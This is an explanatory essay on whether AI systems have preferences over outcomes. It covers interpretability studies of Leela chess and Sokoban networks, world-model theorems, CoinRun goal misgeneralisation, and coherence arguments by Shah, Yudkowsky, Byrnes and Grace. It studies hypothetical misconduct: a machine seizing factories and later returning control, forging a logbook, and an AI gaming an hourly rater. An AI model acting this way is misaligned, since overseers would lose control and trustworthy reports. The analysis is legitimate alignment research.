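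They also found a component that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier, called a probe, identified the later move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. This difference suggests that the probe was using information already in the trained network rather than computing the move itself.

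This early study looked at only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network processes information about several possible move sequences and about positions up to seven moves ahead. The amount of look-ahead varies greatly from position to position.

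A network can also look ahead without using the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found which move the same Leela network would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead.

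In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's own forecast gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. If the network had compared the two moves by this forecast, it would nearly always have picked the correct one.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a learned tendency towards safe play, which makes sense in ordinary games but not in these positions. To test this, they changed the network's internal activity to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before, so caution sometimes helps.

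When the researchers ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training method was not at fault. The network was probably never trained on such positions and carried over a tendency that worked elsewhere.

These mistakes resemble the lever-pressing of an overtrained rat, since the system follows a tendency that used to work instead of using information it already has. A single network can therefore choose by forecast in one position and by habit in another, so it makes more sense to ask how it made a particular choice than to classify the whole network. The full engine usually corrects such mistakes if it searches enough.

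### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns to play Sokoban well through *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning that its designers give it no explicit world model. It learns only from rewards, not from the results of a search as Leela does. It gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step.

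*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a trained network that solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which suggests that it plans. The researchers used probes on its internal activity to predict which way it would later push each box, with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes walked in circles before pushing a box, which gave it time to improve its plan. The researchers found no sign that it compared the values of several plans, but they had little confidence in that negative result.

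Being able to read a plan in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

The third condition has the strongest evidence. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with two routes for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They added a signal meaning "never step here" to its representation of squares on the short route, and a signal for the required direction at the start of the long route. The player then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. The same kind of change for boxes worked in 56% to 81% of cases, while signals from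 untrained probes worked in at most 34%.

Evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the network first plans a blocked route, then switches to a longer one that works. The network also changed its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during play, much as the planner in the small maze adjusts to a bolted door.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the plan forms. The network has sets of units, each set representing movement in one direction, with one unit per grid square. A strongly active "right" unit means a box on that square will go right. Learned connections extend paths from the boxes and the targets, square by square, until they meet. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses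 the weaker.

These connections contain part of a world model, because they encode which square a move leads to. When the researchers wiped the memory carried between steps in the 59 sets of units that hold paths, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other sets lowered it by only 10.5%. The difference was not just due to the number of sets wiped, because wiping 37 randomly chosen path sets still lowered it by 41.3%.

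Training penalised every step, and the network learned to prefer short routes, but its activity along a path doesn't measure the path's length. It usually chooses the shorter path because short paths connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. So the network plans how to get boxes onto targets, but its preference for quick solutions is pseudoconsequentialist, because it usually saves steps without predicting how many each route would take.

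A full devaluation test would be hard to run on this network. The network can respond to a new wall because the wall appears on the board, but no input during play lowers the value of filling a target. That preference is part of the network's weights, so an experimenter would have to retrain the network or edit its internal activity to change it.

### When an agent must have a world model

The Sokoban network developed a partial world model even though its designers didn't require one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model.

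In their theorem, an agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. These combine into sequences, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of simple goals in a sequence is its depth. A goal can also include several sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them.

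The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state can eventually be reached from every other, the probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can see which state it is in. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it must satisfy a *regret bound* for every goal up to some depth n:

P(success with this agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success with the best possible policy)

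Here δ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as that policy would.

The theorem says that the agent's choices are then enough to estimate the probability P that any given action in a given state leads to any given next state. The error in the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a 50% chance, a perfect agent with a depth of 51 gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best policy needs a depth of 101 for the same accuracy.

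The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose the coffee robot faces a door that opens on 75% of tries, independently each time. The experimenter lets it either turn left first and succeed if the door opens at most k times in its next 20 tries, or turn right first and succeed if the door opens more than k times. After that first turn, the robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its first turn depends only on which result is more likely.

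With k set to 14, the door has a 62% chance of opening more than 14 times, so a perfect robot turns right. With k set to 15, the door has a 59% chance of opening at most 15 times, so the robot turns left. The switch comes at 15 out of 20, so the experimenter can estimate the door's chance of opening as 0.75 just by watching which way the robot turns.

A simplified version of this method also recovered world models from agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For some goals, these agents did only as well as the loosest regret bound (δ = 1) requires. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the agents could handle deeper goals.

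The theorem doesn't cover narrow systems trained for a single goal. A chess network takes a position as input but not a goal, so an experimenter can't instruct it to lose a bishop in exactly six moves. Such a network may still have a world model, as the chess and Sokoban results suggest, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

Short-sighted agents can do without a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its very next step, its choices do not usefully narrow down the environment's transition probabilities. Even a far-sighted agent may not need to learn about rare events, because for unlikely transitions the permitted error can be large compared with the probability itself.

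The theorem shows that a general enough set of habits must contain a model of the world, in the sense that someone could work the model out from the agent's choices. It does not show that the agent uses this model to plan by predicting outcomes. For example, a very large table listing the right first action for each of the robot's 20-try goals would contain enough information to recover how often the door opens, but a robot that only looked up its next action in the table would not be forecasting anything.

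*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't always see which state they are in. An agent that chooses randomly must have δ below one half, because otherwise it could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time and reveal nothing.

In the extension to hidden states, the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could act optimally without knowing how the hidden states work. The proof also assumes no penalty for delay, and Cifuentes notes that the result might be false with one.

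Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general. In the original proof, the agent can meet a goal such as "opens exactly 10 times in 20" through any of 184,756 sequences. The new proof uses goals with only two sequences, such as "the door opens five times in a row, or fails to open once". With the 75% door, a perfect robot chooses four openings over one failure, because 0.75⁴ is about 0.32 and the chance of a failure is 0.25. But it chooses one failure over five openings, because 0.75⁵ is about 0.24. From these two choices, we can infer that the door's chance of opening is between about 0.724 and 0.755. For agents without random choices, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original 1/√n.

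### Competent pursuit of the wrong outcome

In the theorem, the experimenter gives the agent its goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward, and the trained policy may track something else that correlated with the reward during training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* when the system stays capable in a new situation but pursues an outcome its designers didn't intend.

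The best-known example is a set of experiments that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. If they placed the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

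During the original training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward. Once the coin was moved away from the end of the level, a preference for the coin could no longer explain the agent's behaviour, even though its designers had rewarded it for reaching the coin.

The result doesn't show whether the agent preferred reaching the end of the level and predicted that running right would take it there, or had just learned to run right and jump over whatever was in the way. Putting the end of the level on the left could test this. An agent that preferred reaching the end and could predict how to get there would turn around instead of running right out of habit. But an agent with that preference might still fail the test if it had never needed to go left in training and so lacked the skill.

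## Must the preferences be about states, or can they be about histories and actions?

A restaurant customer with an onion pizza pays a cent to swap it for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for mushroom, and a third to swap back to onion. The customer now has the same kind of pizza as at the start and is three cents poorer. Decision theorists call this a *money pump* and use it to argue that preferences shouldn't be circular. But whether the customer has made a mistake depends on what the preferences are about.

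### The money pump

Suppose the customer starts with 100 cents and cares only about the final state, meaning the pizza on the table and the money left over. For every swap to be worth making, the customer's ranking has to satisfy three conditions:

(pineapple, 99) is better than (onion, 100)

(mushroom, 98) is better than (pineapple, 99)

(onion, 97) is better than (mushroom, 98)

By transitivity, an onion pizza and 97 cents is then better than an onion pizza and 100 cents. If the customer values money, no ranking of final states can fit all three swaps.

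The assumption about money matters because every course of action is equally good for a customer who is indifferent between all states, so that customer can't make a mistake. Even a ranking of states therefore rules out no course of action unless it contains at least one strict preference.

In Yudkowsky's version, from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the customer pays a cent for one swap and makes the other two for free, which wastes the cent. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy* because another strategy, keeping the original pizza, does strictly better.

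The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes points out that the argument assumes the customer cares which pizza they end up with. Byrnes imagines a customer who doesn't care about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. If each trip is worth five cents of amusement, the customer pays three cents for three trips and gets 15 cents' worth of amusement. The trades and the final state are the same as before, but this customer ranks histories, and the history with three trips is the best one available.

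### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah made the general point in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy at all and define a utility function from it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score. Shah gives three examples of systems that maximise utility in this sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions.

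The construction needs a small repair if a system's actions can end its run early. Suppose a robot's program tells it to drive into a pit at its third step, and to stand still if it somehow hasn't. Over ten steps, a robot that obeys scores 3 and then stops for good. A robot that disobeys once, at the edge of the pit, scores 2 before that step, 0 for it and 7 afterwards, so disobeying looks better. Scoring whole histories fixes this. Every history that the policy could produce gets 1 and every other history gets 0, so

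EU(policy) = Σ_h P(h|policy) U(h) = 1

whatever the probabilities are. The robot that avoids the pit now gets 0.

So if the utility function may depend on the whole history, any behaviour is consistent with "this system maximises expected utility". Shah was answering an argument that a highly intelligent AI would avoid dominated strategies, so it would look like an expected-utility maximiser, and therefore it would pursue goals. The last step fails because a twitching robot also looks like an expected-utility maximiser. The robot could even contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on what it does, much as the Leela network sometimes forecast the better move and played another.

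In Shah's construction, the function U comes from the policy, so someone has to know what the robot will do before writing U down, and U can't be used to predict anything new. The construction doesn't imply that U exists inside the robot. It also doesn't show that preferences are an illusion or that no machine has a utility function.

It also weakens a common worry that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If someone assigns 1 instead of 0 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. The worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about something broad, such as what people value, but these are a very special subset of the possible functions.

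Shah accepts that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but attributes this to people rather than to the theorems. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) states that Shah is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex. Grace disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Others reply that training would remove a preference for going in circles.

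### Fine individuation

Philosophers had already met this problem in describing human choices. Suppose someone picks pineapple pizza over onion, mushroom over pineapple, and onion over mushroom. These choices form a circle only if pineapple pizza is the same outcome in the first choice as in the second. We could instead treat "pineapple when onion was the alternative" and "pineapple when mushroom was the alternative" as different outcomes. If we split each topping this way, there are six outcomes and three unrelated comparisons, so the choices don't conflict.

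This is called the *fine individuation* of outcomes, and sometimes it is plainly right. A guest who takes an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one isn't inconsistent, because taking the last apple is rude. But two choices always differ in some way, if only in when they happen. If every difference may count, nobody's choices can be circular, and transitivity no longer rules out any behaviour.

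One proposed remedy is to ask people whether they had the distinction in mind. Someone who says that pineapple is the same outcome whatever the alternatives were does have circular preferences. This works, but it means we can no longer find the inconsistency from behaviour alone. With a machine, we could check whether its model represents the distinction. A program that doesn't record which options it turned down can't treat pineapple differently depending on what else was on offer.

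The same approach can make the choices in Allais's example consistent. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 may feel worse than winning nothing in an ordinary gamble, in which case the two are different outcomes. Yudkowsky grants that valuing a feeling of certainty isn't mathematically improper, but notes that it can mean caring more about a minute of emotion than about the decision itself. That might be reasonable when buying a stuffed animal, but it is less reasonable when lives are at stake.

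Even whole histories may leave out something a person cares about. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, describes an argument with a friend, Barbara, in which you can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. If you stay, Barbara may or may not shout. You might want to slam the door only if you believe that she would have shouted. But if you leave, the history doesn't include what she would have done had you stayed. There are four possible histories, and ranking them can't express your preference. The outcomes must also include what Barbara would have done, which makes six.

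Game theorists usually define the outcomes of a game as its complete sequences of moves, so ranking histories is standard practice. But Perea treats what counts as an outcome as personal to each player, following Peter Hammond's argument that outcomes should contain everything the decision maker might care about. On that view, we have to specify what counts as a consequence before we can say whether someone chooses by consequences.

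### Future states and everything else

In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing how the world will be after each is over or, more typically, long after. With any other kind of preference, the choice can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action. Examples are a preference for saying what is on one's mind, or for holding a fork in the left hand.

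An agent that cares about the world in both the years 3000 and 4000 still has preferences purely over future states, as long as the period in which it is acting doesn't play a large part in the decision.

The distinction matters because two goals can sound alike when one is about a state and the other is about a history. "People will end up in control" is about a future state, and a machine could achieve it by taking control now and handing it back later. "People will remain in control" is about the whole history and rules out that plan. Suppose one plan makes 1,000 paperclips by seizing the factories for a year, and another makes 600 while people stay in charge throughout. A machine that ranks plans only by their final states picks the first, because it makes more paperclips and people are in control at the end of both. If the machine also values continuous human control as much as 500 paperclips,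 it picks the second plan, which scores 1,100 to the first plan's 1,000.

Byrnes proposes building planners that weigh both kinds of preference, as people do. The planner above makes fewer paperclips than one that cares about nothing else, and Byrnes accepts this cost. Critics object that the proposal is too vague to assess, and Byrnes concedes that nobody knows how to write "people remain in control" as mathematics. Byrnes's defence is that people plan with equally fuzzy ideas, such as going to a football game, which covers the trip, the match and what comes after. That shows such preferences are possible, but not that they would stay intact in a very capable planner. (Byrnes's interest is in machines that accept shutdown and correction.)

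### Records, timescales and outcomes

One objection to Byrnes's distinction is that states contain records of the past. If someone writes down every event in a logbook, a preference about how things go today could be a preference about what the logbook will contain in a hundred years, which is part of a future state.

Byrnes replies with two extreme cases. If the machine can tamper with the logbook, it will forge the entries, so it behaves like any other system that pursues a future state. If the logbook is perfect and nobody can alter it, the machine has to make the events really happen, and we can more simply describe the machine as caring about the events. There is also a more extreme version of the objection, based on physics. If the laws of nature can be run backwards, the exact state of every atom in 2050 determines everything that happened before, so any ranking of histories up to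 2050 is also a ranking of states in 2050. Byrnes regards this as a technicality, because a simple preference for telling the truth now would become an extremely complicated preference about the atoms in 2050.

I think Byrnes is right about the atoms, but everyday cases are less clear. Chess programs store part of the history in the state, such as how often each position has occurred. Designers of other systems can also add a variable for whatever part of the past matters. Storing the whole history soon becomes impractical, because a robot with four possible moves has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves. The boundary between states and histories therefore depends on what a model stores in its state, and a claim about "preferences over states" means little unless it specifies the state variables.

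Another objection is that whether a preference is about a state or a sequence depends on how finely time is divided. A pupil who wants breaks spread evenly through the school day cares about a sequence if each lesson is a separate state, but about a single state if the whole day is one. The critic who raised both objections suggested speaking of preferences over *outcomes* instead, which makes clear that someone has to judge what counts as an outcome and whether it has happened. Byrnes answered that a machine could still rank states of the world at a fixed time, such as midnight on January 1, 2050, and that this would lead to distinctive behaviour.

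"Outcome" is the better general word because it leaves open whether the preferences are about states, histories or actions. But it obscures a difference that matters to Byrnes, which is how far into the future the preferences extend. A machine that optimises the world ten years from now has reason to gather resources and influence, whatever it wants them for. It has much less reason to do so if it cares only about the next five seconds and then acquires new preferences, and no such reason if its preferences are only about what it is doing at this moment. The critic doubted that preferences which change every five seconds are really preferences. Byrnes replied that they are a component of the planning program, which uses them to choose, and not something an observer infers from behaviour.

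A different critic thought Byrnes had drawn the line in the wrong place, because preferences over histories are still preferences about what happens in the world. On this view, a way of ranking policies is consequentialist if it depends only on what happens when a policy runs:

u(π) = v(d(π))

Here d(π) is the history that results from running policy π, and v is the value of that history. A preference for making a particular number inside a neural network as high as possible, whatever the network does, fails this test. A preference for waving an arm passes it, although Byrnes would not count it as a preference over future states. Both definitions are consistent, but Byrnes's is more useful for predicting whether a machine will look for means to a distant end.

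### Four things a machine could rank

If we distinguish a machine from its environment, a utility function can apply to the state of the environment, the machine's observations, its actions, or its internal state. The table gives a version of the coffee robot for each. All four might deliver coffee in ordinary conditions.

| What the robot ranks | What it prefers | What else would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
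| Environment states | Coffee on the desk | Nothing else, if its model is correct |
| Observations | A camera image of a full cup on the desk | A photograph of a cup held in front of the camera |
| Actions | Lowering its tray at the desk | Lowering an empty tray |
| Internal states | A stored estimate that the coffee has arrived | Overwriting the estimate in memory |

As with a chess program and its computer's memory, the robot would use one of these substitutes on purpose only if it could represent the substitute and had an action that would bring it about.

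The row for actions adds a third possible explanation of the CoinRun agent's behaviour, which is that it may have run right because it ranked that action highest. On the screen this would look the same as a habit of running right, and neither requires the agent to predict where running right leads.

A utility function can also combine these objects, which gives 15 possible combinations. A person who tries to do good but refuses to lie cares about both environment states and actions. A question-answering program might value different answers to different questions, so its preferences would depend on both its action and its internal state, which holds the question.

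A machine might even rank its own decision rules, for example by how closely they match the answers a particular person would give. Another machine could behave identically but reach its answers differently, by giving a value of 1 to whatever answer the best rule prescribes and 0 to every other answer. This is Shah's construction again, applied one answer at a time.

Designers do give agents preferences over histories. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents that rank short histories against each other and long ones against each other, but have no preference between a short history and a long one. No single utility function can represent such preferences. This is consistent with Shah, because Shah's function only has to reproduce what a system does, not show which pairs of histories it has no preference between.

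### What did Yudkowsky mean?

In 2025 Byrnes and several critics disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's argument was only ever about future states. Byrnes had written that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect superintelligent AI to care purely about the distant future, at least by default. One critic called this description a straw man.

The critic's evidence was that Yudkowsky usually states what the agent wants before asking whether the agent is consistent. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, for example, a hospital administrator named Robert cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Robert's spending must be consistent with some price per life, because otherwise he could save more lives by spending the same money differently. Yudkowsky writes that logic alone does not prove that Robert must want to save as many lives as possible. The critic admitted that Yudkowsky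 doesn't say what the customer in the pizza example cares about, but thought it was obvious.

Byrnes replied that the essay also discusses whether people could see a powerful AI defeating its own purposes. If the AI's preferences might be about anything, no observer could see that. So either Yudkowsky was assuming preferences about the future without saying so, which was Byrnes's point, or the essay is wrong.

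Formal work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, supports the critics. A commenter on *Consequentialism and corrigibility* pointed out that one of the institute's papers on machines that accept correction defines utility over an action, an observation and a second action, which make up the entire history in its three-step example. Another paper defines reward over histories. Byrnes admitted he hadn't read the second paper, but still thought Yudkowsky's informal discussions assumed preferences about future states. Another participant suggested that Yudkowsky has in mind preferences over whole worlds, including how they unfold.

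Byrnes remained unconvinced but added a note to the original post saying it might misread Yudkowsky. I think the critics are right about the formal papers, but Byrnes is right that the conclusion of the pizza example depends on an unstated assumption. The two sides barely disagreed about the underlying question. Both accepted that a consistency argument must start from a claim about what the agent cares about, and that a capable AI could care about more than future states.

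### Restrictions that make predictions possible

The model starts to make predictions once we limit what the utility function can depend on. The robot with four possible moves on a 10×10 grid without obstacles has about 10^60 policies. If its utility can depend on the whole history, every one of those policies is optimal for some utility function. Suppose instead that the robot prefers to be on one particular square and takes a shortest route there. Even if we don't know which square it prefers, only about 10^27 policies fit that description, or roughly one in 10^33.

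Allowing only preferences about the final state excludes many ordinary preferences. A robot that prefers to stay off the carpet, or to visit every room in turn, would look irrational or aimless if we described it only by where it ends up. We could allow for such preferences by counting every square it passes through, not just the last one. A Markov decision process does something similar when it adds up a reward for each step. But if the rewards can depend on actions in any way we like, Shah's construction applies again, because we can reward exactly the action that the policy takes in each state.

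A less rigid restriction is to require that the preferences be simple. Writing down an arbitrary policy for the grid robot takes 200 bits, but naming a square takes only seven. A short description of what a system wants is informative if it accounts for a long list of what the system does. Shah's utility function is never informative in this way, because it is as long as the policy. This test allows preferences about histories and actions as long as they are simple, so it would admit the customer who enjoys sending the waiter away. Unfortunately, it would also admit the twitching robot, whose utility function is very simple. What counts as simple also depends on the language of the description.

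Another option is to name a resource that the system shouldn't waste. One of Shah's critics gave the example of a bacterium swimming in search of food. It has limited energy, so a consistency theorem yields claims about how it should use that energy, and these could turn out to be false. Shah agreed that the theorems have content in such cases, where the resource is often obvious, but objected to applying them to an AI when we know only that it is intelligent. This approach risks naming the wrong resource, as would happen if someone assumed that the customer was trying to save money.

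Consistency arguments also work for preferences over several dates, or over a total that builds up over time. According to one of Yudkowsky's defenders, they begin to fail only when a system's preferences about its immediate actions outweigh what it wants from the future. For example, someone may refuse to lie even when a lie would get them what they want, but can still plan like any other consequentialist when lying wouldn't help.

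Finally, we can look for preferences inside the machine instead of inferring them from behaviour. Lc0's search uses its score for a draw to compare moves, and that would be true even if another utility function fitted all of Lc0's games equally well. Looking inside the machine avoids the triviality problem altogether when designers wrote the system's preferences into the program. In a trained network, researchers first have to find the ranking, and what they find can depend on which variables they look for.

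## Does competence at a task bring preferences over outcomes with it?

Finding a preference inside a trained network is hard, so it would help if we could infer one from what the network can do. Some alignment researchers think we often can, arguing that a machine that reliably does difficult things must in some sense be pursuing outcomes. Chess engines are a good test, because their skill has grown enormously while their ranking of results has stayed the same.

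### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

By 2023, some people said that large language models had turned out not to want much, and that anyone who had expected AI to behave like an agent should change their mind. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or a book series with lots of foreshadowing. He considers the lack of wants and the weakness at long tasks more or less the same fact.

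Soares uses "wanting" an outcome to mean only that a system causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, however the system works inside. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start talking about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long tasks in the real world bring obstacles that nobody can list in advance. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to the same target. This is what Soares means by wanting, and he admits that the claim seems almost tautological. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the dangers of AI, likewise calls long-horizon problem-solving "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

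Soares notes that chess already has a fairly long horizon, and that an engine that wins however you move also reliably steers the board towards positions where you are checkmated. MIRI's example is Stockfish, which plays at full strength whatever the opponent does but changes its plan as soon as it meets an obstacle.

Soares adds, with even less argument, that the target may differ from the one the system was trained on. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an example. Steven Byrnes, reviewing the post, found its main point correct but familiar, and thought it left out reasons for hope. For example, an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and it could put integrity first when the two conflict.

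### Finding what leads to X without pursuing X

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. One can test this by asking it for Y instead. If it finds good ways to produce Y, it may simply be skilled at predicting the effects of actions.

In the earlier example, the minimax program forecast −5 for move A and 0 for move B, so it played B. Suppose we want the program to lose, while the opponent still tries to win. The forecasts stay the same, but the program picks the lower number and plays A. The preference belongs to the whole program, which combines the search with a ranking. It makes little sense to attribute the preference to the search alone, since the same search works for both aims.

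This switch is harder when training has mixed the skill with the aim. AlphaZero's network suggests moves before any search, and it learned to suggest ones that help it win. If we reversed the values of winning and losing, the program would still begin each search with moves that help it win.

Christiano pointed out that language models already work around obstacles when a prompt asks them to achieve something, and that a different prompt gives them a different target. But arguments that AI is dangerous assume that people can't control what the AI wants. Christiano thought Soares's argument seemed persuasive because it switched between these two senses of "want".

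Another participant described an AI working on a six-month project, with a person rating its latest actions every hour by how much they seem to help. The AI might learn to do whatever looks helpful to the rater and have no interest in how the project turns out. Companies often work this way when a manager who cares about next year directs employees who care about today's work.

A defender of Soares answered with an earlier comment in which Soares argued that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. Even in chess, no program could print all its moves at the start, because there are too many possible replies. Someone has to run it again after each one. A planner for the real world would also have to keep running, so people would still have to worry about what it is aiming at. The critics replied that asking a system for a good action many times is not very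 different from asking once. A chess engine that receives a new position before each move can steer a whole game, but its user could still start asking for losing moves halfway through.

Another defender agreed that AI would be much safer if people could see its wants and set them with a prompt, but said these would still be wants. Whether competence brings wants is a separate question from whether people can control them. Christiano answered that language models already want things by this standard, so it was unclear what Soares meant by saying that they mostly don't. The defender replied that wanting comes in degrees, and that prompting a model or running it in a loop makes it want things more.

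One critic tried to turn the dispute into a forecast, giving a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. The critic was 85% confident that, if this happened, systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. A defender of Soares replied that "tool-like" was almost the whole disagreement and that nobody knew how to measure it.

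I think Christiano's objection succeeds against the stronger reading of Soares's claim. If an arrangement of programs and people keeps reaching the same distant result, something in it must keep the target the same. Success alone doesn't show whether that something is, for example, a number in the code, a tendency in a trained network, a prompt or a manager.

### Does a stronger engine want to win more?

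By Soares's definition, a stronger chess engine wants to win more than a weaker one does, because it wins from more positions and against better opponents. But an engine can start winning more often for two different reasons.

A chess engine may change its move because it forecasts better, as when a deeper search finds that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate. Or it may change its move because it ranks the results differently. When Lc0 counts a draw as a loss and switches from a quiet move to a sharp one, it accepts a bigger risk of losing for a better chance of winning, and in that sense it has a stronger preference for winning.

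Expected-utility theory describes preferences only in this comparative sense. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, scoring a win as +10 and a loss as −10 would not give the engine a stronger desire to win.

Most of the progress in chess engines has come from better forecasts, so the engines have become much stronger without having a stronger preference for winning.

### Predicting a strong player by the result

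In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a brilliant chess player if you can't predict his moves. Suppose Kasparov plays Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for world champion. Yudkowsky can only guess each player's next move by looking for the best one, so he would make the same guess for either player in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only his prediction of who will win.

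A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that the same is true of coins. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but in 1,000 tosses the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time, even though the coin presumably has no preference for that result.

A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* answers a similar objection about a pinball machine. If you know the chance that the ball bounces left or right at each point, you can work out that it will reach the bottom. But knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win. You expect him to win because you know which result his moves are good at producing. Guesses about individual moves can't be the reason, because in Yudkowsky's example they are the same for both players.

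An amateur can often best predict the moves of a very strong chess player, such as Stockfish, by asking what would win. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) turns this into a definition, under which a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to treat it as maximising something. Shah's twitching robot doesn't meet it, because a program that just prints "twitch" predicts the robot as well as treating it as a maximiser does, and is much shorter.

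Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it pursues some goal, and asked whether they should worry about laptops taking over the world. The example shows that the definition depends on what the observer knows. Someone who could work through Stockfish's code quickly enough would predict every move without thinking about winning, but the engine would still choose its moves in the same way.

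### Pressure to become coherent

Competence might strengthen any preferences a system already has and make them more consistent, even if it doesn't guarantee preferences. Katja Grace makes this argument against Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace accepts the point but thinks it leaves out probability. Consistency requirements may rule out no behaviour, but they can make some behaviour more likely, because they apply to a system's actual preferences and not just to what an observer sees.

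Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than $5 bought at the start. If the program has internal preferences for gym access and for money but weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standard and has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

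Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one are happily chatting, while the couple in the other are arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second probably will once the argument is over.

The pressure towards consistency can act on the system itself, on the people or training process that shape it, or through competition with more consistent systems. Grace expects it to change a system's preferences only slightly, making them more consistent. For example, a system that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, and is unlikely to start preferring one particular sequence of trades. Because it wastes less, it will also pursue its preferred outcomes more effectively.

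AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists conditions for this to happen without outside help. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to matter to it. It must also treat the losses as a reason to change its preferences, rather than conclude that losing money is good because each trade was good. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still make inconsistent choices in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

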